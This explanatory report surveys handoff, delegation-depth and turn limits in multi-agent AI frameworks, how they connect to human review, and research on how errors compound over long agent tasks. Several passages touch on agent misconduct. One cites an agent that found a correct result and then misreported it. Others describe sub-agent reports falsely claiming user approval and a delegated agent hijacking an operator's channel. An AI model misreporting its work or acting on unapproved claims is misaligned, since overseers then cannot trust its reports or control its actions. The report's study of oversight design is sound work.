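# Limits on AI Agent Handoffs Before Human Review, and the Evidence on How Often to Review

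## What does a handoff limit count, and what happens when it is reached?

A handoff limit is the maximum number of times that work may pass from one AI agent to another before it must stop or go to a person. Companies now build workflows in which each agent takes over what the previous one produced, so an early mistake can pass through several agents before a person sees it. Some designers and rule-makers therefore propose that a person review the work after a fixed number of handoffs. To judge whether any evidence favours one number over another, we first need to know what the number counts, and existing software counts several different things under similar names.

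### Agents, steps, handoffs and sub-agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model alone only produces text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes three things it needs before that text can change anything: a harness (the software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions), an environment in which actions have effects, and a person or institution that delegates the work. The harness, not the model, counts handoffs and stops the agent at the limit, so two products that run on the same model can have quite different limits.

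OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for software developers, describes the basic loop. The software sends the current input to the model. If the model returns a finished answer, the loop ends. If it returns tool calls (such as requests to search a database or send an email), the software runs the tools, adds the results to the input and calls the model again. If it returns a handoff, the software makes another agent the current one and the loop continues. From here on, a step is one action by an agent, such as a tool call, together with the result it reads. Software often counts calls to the model instead, and since one call can produce several tool calls, a cap of 20 calls can allow more than 20 steps.

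A handoff is the passing of a task, or part of one, from one agent to another. Developers often use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it only when a specialist agent takes control and owns the reply. When a manager agent keeps control and calls the specialist for help, OpenAI describes the specialist as an agent used as a tool. Pydantic's *Multi-agent Applications*, the guide to another toolkit, draws a similar distinction. In "delegation" the calling agent takes back control once the helper finishes, while in a "hand-off" the agents run in succession and either program code or a person decides which one runs next. The broader definition is more useful for questions about review, because in both arrangements one agent has to work from what another passed to it.

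The helper in a delegation is a sub-agent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of the task and report back. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, written for users of its coding agent Claude Code, a sub-agent usually sees neither the earlier conversation nor the files the parent agent has already read. It works from the parent's summary of the task and returns only a summary of its work. The parent may wait for the answer, or it may start several sub-agents at the same time, as the software developer Simon Willison describes on his blog.

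### One contract, several counts

Suppose a company has five agents handle a vendor contract in sequence. The first reads the contract, the second checks the legal terms, the third negotiates changes, the fourth approves the result and the fifth pays the vendor. Each takes about six steps, for a total of about 30. The legal checker also starts two sub-agents that report back to it. One compares the liability clause with company policy, and the other looks up the vendor's registration. The company then sets a limit of 5.

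| What the limit counts | Value in the example | Effect of a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 30 | Stops the run while the first agent is still reading |
| Handoffs in sequence | 4 | None |
| Handoffs in total | 6 | Holds back the last handoff, from approver to payer |
| Delegation depth | 1 | None |
| Sub-agents running at once | 2 | None |

The same limit stops the work almost immediately under one count, just before payment under another, and not at all under the other three. Even the total is debatable, since a rule that also counted the two reports from the sub-agents would give 8. Where a limit on the total takes effect also depends on details that have little to do with risk. Here it happens to stop the work before payment, which is a sensible point for a person to review it. If the legal checker had started three sub-agents, the same limit would have stopped the contract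 one stage earlier, before it reached the approver.

A cap on steps can apply to each agent or to the whole workflow. Anthropic's setting limits the turns of a single sub-agent, while Spectra's *Guard Rails*, the guide to limits in a framework for multi-agent workflows, describes a cap on model calls across all agents. A limit of ten steps per agent would never interrupt work on the contract, but a limit of ten in total would end it during the legal check. In Pydantic's toolkit, a sub-agent's work counts towards its parent's total only if the programmer passes the parent's usage record to the sub-agent, which the guide recommends but the toolkit does not require.

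Spectra limits sequential handoffs and delegation separately, so the legal checker's two helpers would leave the count of sequential handoffs at 4. If the negotiator sent the contract back for a second legal check, however, that loop would raise the count to 6 with the same five agents. Spectra has a separate setting for such revisits and forbids them by default.

Delegation depth is the number of levels of sub-agents below the first agent. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the documentation of another agent program, puts the main agent at level 0 and its direct sub-agents at level 1, and Anthropic counts the same way. Depth does not measure the number of sub-agents. An agent that starts fifty sub-agents has a depth of 1 if none of them starts its own. Depth does affect how many agents are between the work and whoever reads the final report, because in OpenClaw each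 agent receives reports only from the sub-agents directly below it and condenses them before reporting upwards.

Finally, a concurrency cap limits how many sub-agents run at the same time. OpenAI offers one for its hosted agents and does not count the coordinating agent toward it. A concurrency cap does not limit the total, because an agent that may run two sub-agents at once can still start hundreds, two at a time. It also may not limit how many run at once across a whole tree of agents. OpenClaw applies the cap to each parent separately, so two sub-agents that each start two more make six. A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a depth cap next to the concurrency cap and warned that the concurrency cap did not remove the cost of deeper nesting. By September 2026, OpenAI listed only the concurrency cap.

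The counts also depend on how the agents are arranged, even when the work stays the same. If a manager agent is in charge of the contract and calls the five specialists one after another as tools, there are no handoffs in OpenAI's narrow sense. In the wide sense there are 7, five from the manager and two from the legal checker, and the delegation depth rises from 1 to 2. A limit of "no more than five handoffs" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the arrangement of agents and which passes of work count.

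### What happens at the limit

In OpenAI's toolkit, a run that exceeds its turn limit ends in an error unless the developer has set up another response. LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out agents and tools as a graph, behaves in much the same way. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* attributes the error in many cases to an infinite loop, such as two nodes that keep sending work to each other. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* advises developers who need more steps to set a higher limit. An error can also cause finished work to be lost. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, one developer reported being unable to retrieve the last tool result when runs ended at the limit, although part of the work seemed complete. This is a single user's account, but the same problem could matter for the contract, where a cap of 27 steps would stop the run halfway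 through the payment agent's work, perhaps with the money sent and no record of it.

Developers can prevent a run from ending in an error. OpenAI lets them attach a handler that replaces the error with a prepared closing message, and LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a run can track its remaining steps and return what it has before they run out. An agent can also summarise its progress and stop. The user then receives a message or partial result, but no one is required to review it, and the user can restart the run with a higher limit.

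Sometimes a run continues after it reaches the limit. When a Spectra workflow reaches its cap on handoffs, the software blocks the transfer and the current agent has to carry on by itself. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, a sub-agent at the maximum depth lacks the tool for starting others. If the company capped the contract at three handoffs in sequence, the approving agent could not pass the contract to the payment agent, and no person would be notified. If the approving agent also had the payment tool, the cap would not prevent it from paying the vendor itself.

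A limit leads to oversight only if it triggers human review in the strict sense, meaning that a person must inspect the work and can approve, correct or stop it before it continues. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how software can pause a run for approval. When the run reaches a call to a sensitive tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, waits for an approval or a rejection, and then resumes the same run. The wait can be long, and the mechanism also works after a handoff or inside a nested agent, but the number of handoffs does not trigger it. Spectra also lets an agent that cannot finish escalate to a person, under a setting separate from the caps. A company that wants a person to review the contract after the fifth handoff must therefore connect the handoff counter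 to the pause on its own.

A handoff limit can therefore serve as a runaway guard or as a review requirement. A runaway guard protects against loops and cost. Its designer hopes that normal work never reaches it, so a run that does has probably gone wrong, and raising the limit is a routine fix. A review requirement is set so that normal work does reach it, because that is when a person checks the work, and raising it reduces oversight. A framework's default cap is no evidence that a person should review work at that interval, since most of the documentation above describes caps meant to stop nodes from calling each other endlessly.

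### The forms of human review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It adds that with commercial agents, the overseer is often the user, who requested the work and must then approve it. Review can happen at several points, and in the contract, a review at each point would catch different things.

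A manager can approve a plan before the agents act. The manager reads that the agents will ask for 60 days to pay and refuse automatic renewal, and corrects the plan if that is not what the company wants. This takes little effort and catches misunderstandings of purpose, but it cannot catch an agent misreading a clause an hour later. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents and found four forms of oversight: configuring the agent before giving any instruction, planning jointly with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the researchers do not present the four forms as a complete list.

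Approval before an action is the narrowest form. For example, an agent proposes to send a payment and waits for approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that pause before every potentially consequential action, and others that run freely until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. Such a signal is a trigger, meaning a condition other than a count that calls for review. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or unusual, and accepts logging with a later check for low-risk navigation.

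A checkpoint is a point in the workflow where a person reviews the work, and the review interval is the number of steps or handoffs between two checkpoints. A handoff limit would create such checkpoints if reaching it led to review. A reviewer at a checkpoint has a harder job than someone who approves a single payment, because the reviewer must assess everything the agents have done since the last checkpoint. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Much depends on what that context includes, because a reviewer who sees only the legal checker's summary of two sub-agents' summaries may approve the contract without seeing the liability clause.

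A user can also watch the run and interrupt it, which requires no fixed stopping point but does require someone to be watching. Alternatively, a person can review the work afterwards. This is adequate for a draft contract that nobody has signed, but it can't stop a payment that has already left the bank, so Zhu and Cai classify a question that comes after an irreversible act as notification.

### Review effort against late discovery

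Suppose the reading agent misreads the price in step 3. A person who reviewed every step would find the mistake immediately, but would have to do 30 reviews per contract. A person who reviewed the output of each of the five agents would find it at the end of step 6, and four steps would have to be redone. With a single review at the end, the company would have to redo 28 steps, and would already have negotiated on the wrong price and paid it.

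That comparison overstates the benefit of frequent review because it assumes that the reviewer finds the error whenever they look. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none puts no limits on the agents' autonomy. *Agent-Native Applications* likewise warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. If so, a reviewer is less likely to catch an error at the thirtieth approval of the day than at the first, and halving the interval between reviews does not halve the number of errors that get through.

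The balance depends on the per-step error rate and the detection rate. The per-step error rate is the probability that a step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. The detection rate is the share of the errors present at a checkpoint that the reviewer finds. A company that knew both rates, the cost of a review and the cost of a late correction could calculate a review interval for its contracts instead of picking a round number. Dhanorkar and colleagues report no such calculation by the developers they interviewed. These developers settled for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

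## Who has proposed or built such limits, and what numbers do they use?

Most of the numbers in use are software defaults. They typically allow one to three levels of sub-agents, around ten handoffs, or ten to several hundred model calls, and developers chose most of them to stop loops and contain costs. Proposals that bring in a person are rarer and usually depend more on the kind of action, such as a payment or a deletion, than on a count. Official rules call for effective human oversight but don't specify how many steps may pass before it.

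### Defaults in agent frameworks

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework developers use to build their own agents, limits the number of turns in a run. *Runner*, OpenAI's reference page for the function that starts a run, defines a turn as one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. The page gives the default limit only as a named constant, but Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference, puts it at 10. A handoff does not reset the count, because the next agent runs in the same loop. If the company with the vendor contract used the SDK with its default limit, the run would end in an error during the legal check, since the reading agent alone needs about six turns.

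The framework also runs input guardrails (automatic checks on incoming material) only for the first agent. The legal checker therefore receives the reading agent's output without such a check, no matter how few handoffs the company allows.

The tutorial site Machine Learning Plus gives LangGraph's default limit as 25 steps and counts every node that runs as one step. A reply based on the source code, in nirgi's forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, instead counts supersteps, which are rounds in which all the nodes that are ready run at the same time. If five agents examine a contract in parallel, that is five steps according to the tutorial and one according to the forum reply, so the same limit could allow five times as much work. Neither source is official documentation, and current releases may use a different default.

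LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the default limit in normal operation. It gives 1,000 as an example of a higher limit, which is forty times the tutorial's 25. An increase that large is suitable for a limit meant to stop runaway execution, but not for one meant to require human review.

Spectra has separate defaults of 10 handoffs in a chain, a delegation depth of 3, and 500 model calls across all agents. When a supervising agent reaches the depth limit, the software rejects the delegation and the supervisor has to continue with the information it already has. The sample workflow that Spectra recommends as a good default style for production allows only 5 handoffs, 100 model calls and, for its coding agent, a delegation depth of 1. The guide explains what each limit prevents, such as circular handoffs and excessive cost, but not why the software's default is 10 handoffs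 when the recommended workflow has 5.

Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*, from the documentation of a small open-source project, describes a turn limit that is not a fixed default. The software computes it from the complexity of the task, the speed of the model and the time allowed. Harder tasks get more turns, and so do faster models when the time allowed is equal. Developers can override the result with an exact number, for example to give every model the same limit in a benchmark. Giving harder tasks more turns makes sense for a limit meant to stop runaway agents, because those tasks need more work. It would probably be backwards for a review interval, since agents would go longest without review on the tasks where they are most likely to make mistakes.

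### Limits in coding agents

Coding agents are finished products, so their defaults affect many users who never look at the settings. In June 2026, the documentation for OpenAI's coding agent Codex listed a default delegation depth of 1 and a default limit of 6 agent threads open at once. OpenAI advised users to keep the depth at 1 unless they specifically needed more. With deeper nesting, a broad instruction could lead agents to keep starting further agents, which would increase token use, delay and the load on the user's computer. These are engineering reasons, and none concerns the accuracy of the work or a person's ability to check it.

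At that time, Codex started a sub-agent only when the user asked for one. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog, describes a newer "proactive" mode in which Codex may start sub-agents without being asked, for example when a task matches the description of a custom agent. The depth and thread caps still apply, and they matter more because the user no longer decides on each delegation. Each sub-agent also inherits the parent session's security restrictions. OpenAI had stopped listing the depth cap by September 2026, so the default of 1 may no longer apply.

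Codex handles human approval separately from these caps. During an interactive session, an approval request can come from a sub-agent the user isn't watching. Codex shows which agent sent the request, and the user can open that agent's thread before deciding. If no user is available to answer, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. Whether a person is involved in a workflow can therefore depend on when it runs.

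When a sub-agent in Claude Code reaches its turn limit, the software returns its output to the parent agent, marked as partial. The parent can then resume the sub-agent, so an agent decides whether work continues past the limit. Anthropic also doesn't give sub-agents the tool for asking the user questions. A legal checker running as a sub-agent could not ask the company which liability cap it prefers, and would have to guess or mention the problem in its report.

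Permission requests from sub-agents reach the user with the sub-agent's name attached. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it also covers the main conversation, so one hurried answer can remove many later requests. Claude Code also attaches a notice to each sub-agent's report that any claim of approval inside the report carries no authority from the user. Without this notice, a parent agent could read "the payment has been approved" in a report and act on it, although no person had approved anything.

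By default, OpenClaw allows each agent 5 active sub-agents at a time, to prevent runaway fan-out from a single agent. Because the cap applies to each parent separately, three levels of sub-agents could have 155 active at once (5 plus 25 plus 125). The person at the top may still receive only one report, so the cap is a poor measure of how much work that person would have to review.

### Two research systems with fixed depths

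Researchers have also built depth limits into their own systems. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps an agent running for weeks and lets it delegate to seven kinds of specialist. The default delegation depth is 3. Each specialist also has its own turn limit, from 5 for the planner to 10 for the agent that runs code.

Springdrift's specialists cannot ask the human operator for input and report only through the results they return. Brady justifies this restriction as a way to prevent a delegated agent from hijacking the operator's channel. It protects the operator from manipulation and too many messages, but a specialist's doubts reach a person only if every agent above it passes them on. Springdrift partly compensates by adding a warning to the result when a specialist's tool calls have failed, so that the agent above knows the result may be unreliable.

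An automated safety check also examines every tool call before it runs. A second check examines finished replies, and it is simpler when the operator is present because Brady treats the operator as the quality check. Human review in Springdrift therefore depends on whether someone is in the conversation, not on delegation depth.

The evidence for the system comes from one deployment with one operator over 23 days, which Brady calls anecdotal and offers to illustrate the design. The software kept running through 714 model timeouts and several sub-agent crashes. But a single deployment can hardly show whether a depth of 3 works better than 2 or 4, and Brady presents 3 only as a default.

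*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter limit for a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web. The main agent can start sub-agents, which have the same search tools but cannot delegate, so the depth is always 1. For each subtask, the main agent writes a brief explaining why the subtask matters, what is already established and which directions have been ruled out. The sub-agent works from this brief alone and returns a report with citations for every important conclusion.

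Lan and colleagues want the main agent to make all decisions about the research direction, because only it sees the results of every subtask. They warn that errors would accumulate if the main agent trusted the reports without checking them. A single level of delegation makes checking easier because the main agent reads each report directly and can follow its citations, while a second level would leave it judging summaries of summaries.

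However, the benchmark results do not test that advantage. SearchSwarm scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires long web searches, while the model it started from scored 43.4 without any method for managing its limited working memory. The 24.7-point gain reflects the training and the sub-agents together, and it does not show whether a second level would have helped or hurt. The system also stops for reasons unrelated to review. An agent that runs out of space for text (128,000 tokens for the main agent, 64,000 for a sub-agent) must give a final answer from what it has found so far.

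### Proposals for when a person should step in

In the blog post *Delegation Depth Limits*, kody-w makes the most specific claim about where delegation fails and recommends that operators enforce a hard limit of three hops. The post argues that some of the operator's intent is lost at each handoff, because the orchestrating agent shortens the request, a manager agent summarises the constraints, and a worker agent compresses the history to fit its available space. By this account, most of the intent is gone after three hops, so a person should break down any task that needs more before the agents start.

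The mechanism is plausible, but the post contains no data, experiment or citation to support the number. Its central claim is that the signal-to-noise ratio drops below zero "after exactly three hops". The ratio can be negative only on a logarithmic scale, and placing the crossing at exactly three hops would require measuring both signal and noise. kody-w reports no such measurements. kody-w also describes the agent reached by the third hop as already suffering from "context collapse" and working with invented constraints, which, if accurate, would imply a limit of two hops, not three.

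*Portal Walkthrough*, part of a January 2026 playbook for financial firms, comes closer to a usable rule. It explains how to limit delegation in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. The playbook is a GitHub project with no regulatory force. It sets a maximum delegation depth of 0 for personal productivity tools, 2 for agents that a team shares, and 3 for agents in controlled use across an enterprise. Before delegating, an agent compares a counter with the maximum. If the counter has reached the maximum, the run either returns an error or goes to a person.

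The playbook sets its highest depth limit for its most heavily regulated category, apparently because that category has other controls. Firms must add human checkpoints for sensitive steps, stop delegation after repeated failures (three in a row by default) and receive alerts in real time. In a sample workflow for client requests, a person must approve the work before the agents verify a customer's identity or execute a transaction, and whenever confidence falls below 0.8. A normal run would therefore stop for approval of a sensitive action well before it reached the depth limit. The playbook gives no data to support its depth limits or the 0.8 threshold.

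Its counter may also measure total handoffs rather than depth. The counter starts at 0 and rises by one with each call to another agent. In the sample workflow, the first agent calls an account agent and a transaction-history agent, and the account agent calls an identity-verification agent. That makes three calls but only two levels below the first agent. Unless the software lowers the counter when an agent returns, the next call would trigger the limit even though the depth never exceeded 2. A firm that copied these instructions could therefore limit total handoffs while believing it limited depth. The firm would also have to pause the sample's 90-second timeout on the whole chain while a person decides, or most reviews would come too late.

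Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* sets no maximum number of handoffs. It recommends that an agent pass work to another agent when the task requires different capabilities, and to a person when confidence falls below a threshold, the stakes are high or the agent has used up its permitted retries. The retry limit is the only count among these conditions, and it counts failed attempts, so an agent that makes a confident mistake on the first try would never reach it. AWS advises developers to define escalation to agents separately from escalation to people, so that routine tasks do not tire out reviewers and high-stakes decisions still reach them.

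The same guidance covers a failure that no handoff limit could catch, in which two agents wait for each other indefinitely while each appears to be working normally. No handoffs take place during the wait, so the count doesn't rise. AWS recommends a time limit for this case, after which the software reassigns the task, notifies a person, or does both. AWS presents all of this as best practice and cites no figures on how often agents fail or how quickly reviewers tire.

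Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind make the broadest proposal, in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, so someone must remain accountable for the outcome. They distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. For example, a review after every fifth handoff would be periodic, and a review before every payment would be event-triggered.

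Tomašev and colleagues worry about long chains because agents tend to carry out any instruction that does not clearly violate their rules. If the first agent slightly misunderstands the user, the second and third may pass the misunderstanding along without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permitted but ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or ask a person to verify it. This would bring in a person when the ambiguity arises, whether at the first handoff or the eighth, but only if the agents recognise it. A fixed limit on handoffs would trigger a review even if the agents missed the ambiguity.

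They say that how strictly people oversee a task should depend on properties such as how severe a failure would be, how hard the result is to verify and whether anyone can undo the effects. Executing a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an external email needs stricter control than drafting an email. They also borrow the term "span of control" from research on human organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, they consider it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. They expect the answer to depend on the task and on how much reliability matters, so they would probably reject a single number for all workflows.

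Tomašev and colleagues suggest that rigid verification procedures can work in stable environments, but that uncertain situations call for escalating problems as they arise. The company could therefore use checkpoints set in advance for standard vendor contracts and rely more on escalation when negotiating with a new kind of supplier. However, the argument rests largely on an analogy with human organisations, which cannot be used to determine a review interval for AI agents.

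### Law and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for hiring and assessing creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

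Article 14 does not set a maximum number of steps or handoffs. The one number it contains is a minimum number of reviewers. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This rule does not limit how much work the system may do beforehand. The vendor contract workflow would probably not count as high-risk, the category Article 14 covers.

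Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) recommends that organisations define the checkpoints at which a person must give approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. Neither framework sets a number of steps or handoffs before human review.

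A company could use a handoff limit as part of its oversight under any of these texts, but the limit alone would probably not be enough. Oversight would be ineffective if the limit stopped the contract workflow after the payment, or if the reviewer saw too little information to notice a wrong price.

### The numbers side by side

| Source | Number | What it counts | What happens at the limit | Reason offered |
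|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessl, on OpenAI's Agents SDK | 10 | Model calls in a run | Error or prepared message | None stated |
| Machine Learning Plus, on LangGraph | 25 | Steps in a graph | Error | Prevents infinite loops |
| Spectra | 10 | Handoffs in a chain | Agent continues alone | Keeps coordination bounded |
| Spectra | 3 | Delegation depth | Supervisor continues alone | Keeps coordination bounded |
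| OpenAI, on Codex in June 2026 | 1 | Delegation depth | No deeper nesting | Cost, delay, predictability |
| OpenClaw | 5 | Active sub-agents per agent | No additional active sub-agents | Prevents runaway fan-out |
| Brady | 3 | Delegation depth | No deeper delegation | None stated for the number |
| Lan and colleagues | 1 | Delegation depth | Sub-agents cannot delegate | Main agent keeps core judgment |
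| kody-w | 3 | Hops from the human operator | Operator breaks down the task first | Loss of intent |
| *Portal Walkthrough* | 0, 2 or 3 | Delegation depth by type of use | Error or human review | Type of use |

None of these numbers is based on a published comparison of error rates under different limits. Lan and colleagues report benchmark results, but these compare whole systems and do not isolate the effect of depth. The other numbers reflect engineering judgement or, in kody-w's case, an assertion.

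The number 3 appears four times in the table, but the limits do not all count from the same place, so the shared number does not necessarily mean that the designers agree. kody-w counts from the human operator, so its three hops reach only two levels below the first agent. The sample workflow in *Portal Walkthrough* labels the first agent as level 1, so its third level is also a delegation depth of 2. Spectra and Springdrift limit delegation depth itself to 3.

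## How fast do errors accumulate as a task gets longer?

Longer tasks fail more often, but researchers have not found a single rate at which failures grow. The usual calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that one mistake ruins the whole task. On those assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, which slows the decline in success rate, and build on others, which speeds it up.

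### The standard calculation

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets both steps of a two-step task right with probability p × p, and all n steps of an n-step task right with probability pⁿ.

| Steps right | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Chance falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
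| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

The vendor contract takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1% chance of error, about three quarters of contracts would be free of mistakes. At 5%, about one in five would be.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(p). Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% improves a single step by less than one percentage point, but it lets the agent complete a task about ten times longer. A limit of 20 steps that suits one model could therefore be far too strict for its successor.

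Poor results from a long process do not by themselves show that this formula applies. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of using a language model to answer plain-English questions about a body of software. In one version, the model worked as an agent that called search tools in a loop, and in another it filled in a structured form from which ordinary code wrote the search. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the agent answered 25.0% of the questions correctly and the form-based version 58.3%. Narasimhan suggests that the agent's errors compounded, since it took 4.8 steps on average and even 90% accuracy per step would give only about 59% overall.

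But Narasimhan did not measure accuracy per step. The 90% is an illustration, and the formula produces the agent's actual result only if accuracy per step is about 75%. The versions also differed in other ways. In 8 of 60 trials, the agent used up its ten steps without giving an answer, and it sometimes found the right result and then misreported it. Narasimhan acknowledges that the compounding hypothesis is "structural rather than experimentally isolated". Isolating it would require changing only the number of steps while keeping the tools and the type of question the same.

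### Do all steps carry the same risk?

The formula assumes equal error rates, independent steps, no self-correction and no harmless errors. If the steps aren't independent and one mistake makes the next more likely, the share of flawless runs stays the same, because it depends only on each step's chance of going right when all earlier steps went right. But the flawed runs contain more mistakes and are harder to rescue.

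The assumption of equal error rates fails even in very simple work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model had to number a record, add two integers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no numbering mistakes in 20 runs. Its error rate for processing the current record stayed between roughly 0.4% and 0.5% per step, while its error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

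Part of that rise comes from the test's design, because a code could not reappear after a gap of 300 steps until late in the run. However, the model also reported new codes as repeats more often, once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. In the contract workflow, copying a date and remembering whether a clause contradicts a much earlier one would each count as one step, though the second may be far riskier.

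*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a larger study with different tasks, gives the constant-rate formula more support. It covers 10,664 runs across 36 combinations of model and task, and a constant-rate decline fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a critical length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point. A reviewer who checked such a model before the drop would find almost no errors. The study compared the constant-rate curve only with a threshold and a straight line, so a rate that rises or falls slowly could still fit better. The kind of task also affected the decline almost as much as the choice of model, which makes it hard to apply an error rate from one workflow to another.

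### How one mistake leads to others

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so easy that length would be the main difficulty. A model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, it looks up one word and adds its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

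The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy had dropped somewhat even with a fully correct history, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors in the history increased.

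Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, and a history full of errors may make further errors more likely. Very large models lost almost no accuracy when the history was correct, but they made more mistakes when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier answers from the history reduced it.

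Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. Qwen3 models trained this way kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, correctly added 2,176 numbers in one turn at least 80% of the time. By the standard formula, that is about one error per 10,000 additions. Agents built on such models may be less prone to self-conditioning, but in this task the researchers supplied the plan and all the facts. Real agents also have to decide what to do, and a mistaken decision can persist in ways that a wrong sum does not.

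Serval tested mistakes in a value that the model carries forward. Around step 100, the experiment replaced the model's record number with one that was 10 too high. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When the software placed the correct number before every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Because the software repeated the correct number each time, the experiment does not show that a single correction would be enough. A person who corrects a wrong price in the contract might therefore also have to remove that price from the notes that later agents read.

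### When agents repair their mistakes

Self-correction can offset a high error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about 60% if they also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

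Recovery has such a large effect because a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so only one error in six is fatal. This lowers the rate of fatal errors from 3% to about 0.5% per step. If one error in six were also fatal in the contract example, where the error rate is 1% per step, about 95% of contracts would avoid a fatal error instead of 74%. These recovery rates are invented for illustration, and the agent cannot recover once the money has gone to the wrong account.

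Measured recovery rates are harder to find. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older GPT-4. Its edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after a failed edit it eventually recovered only 57.2% of the time. This does not prove that the first failure caused later ones, because difficult code would produce both.

Newer models seem to recover better from errors. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the same failed action.

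### The half-life model and METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by how many steps an agent takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant failure rate for each minute a person would need explained METR's early results fairly well. This is the pⁿ formula with n counting minutes instead of steps.

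In this model, each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. The model therefore predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's figures.

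Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. At a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, close enough for Ord to attribute the difference to noise. But METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

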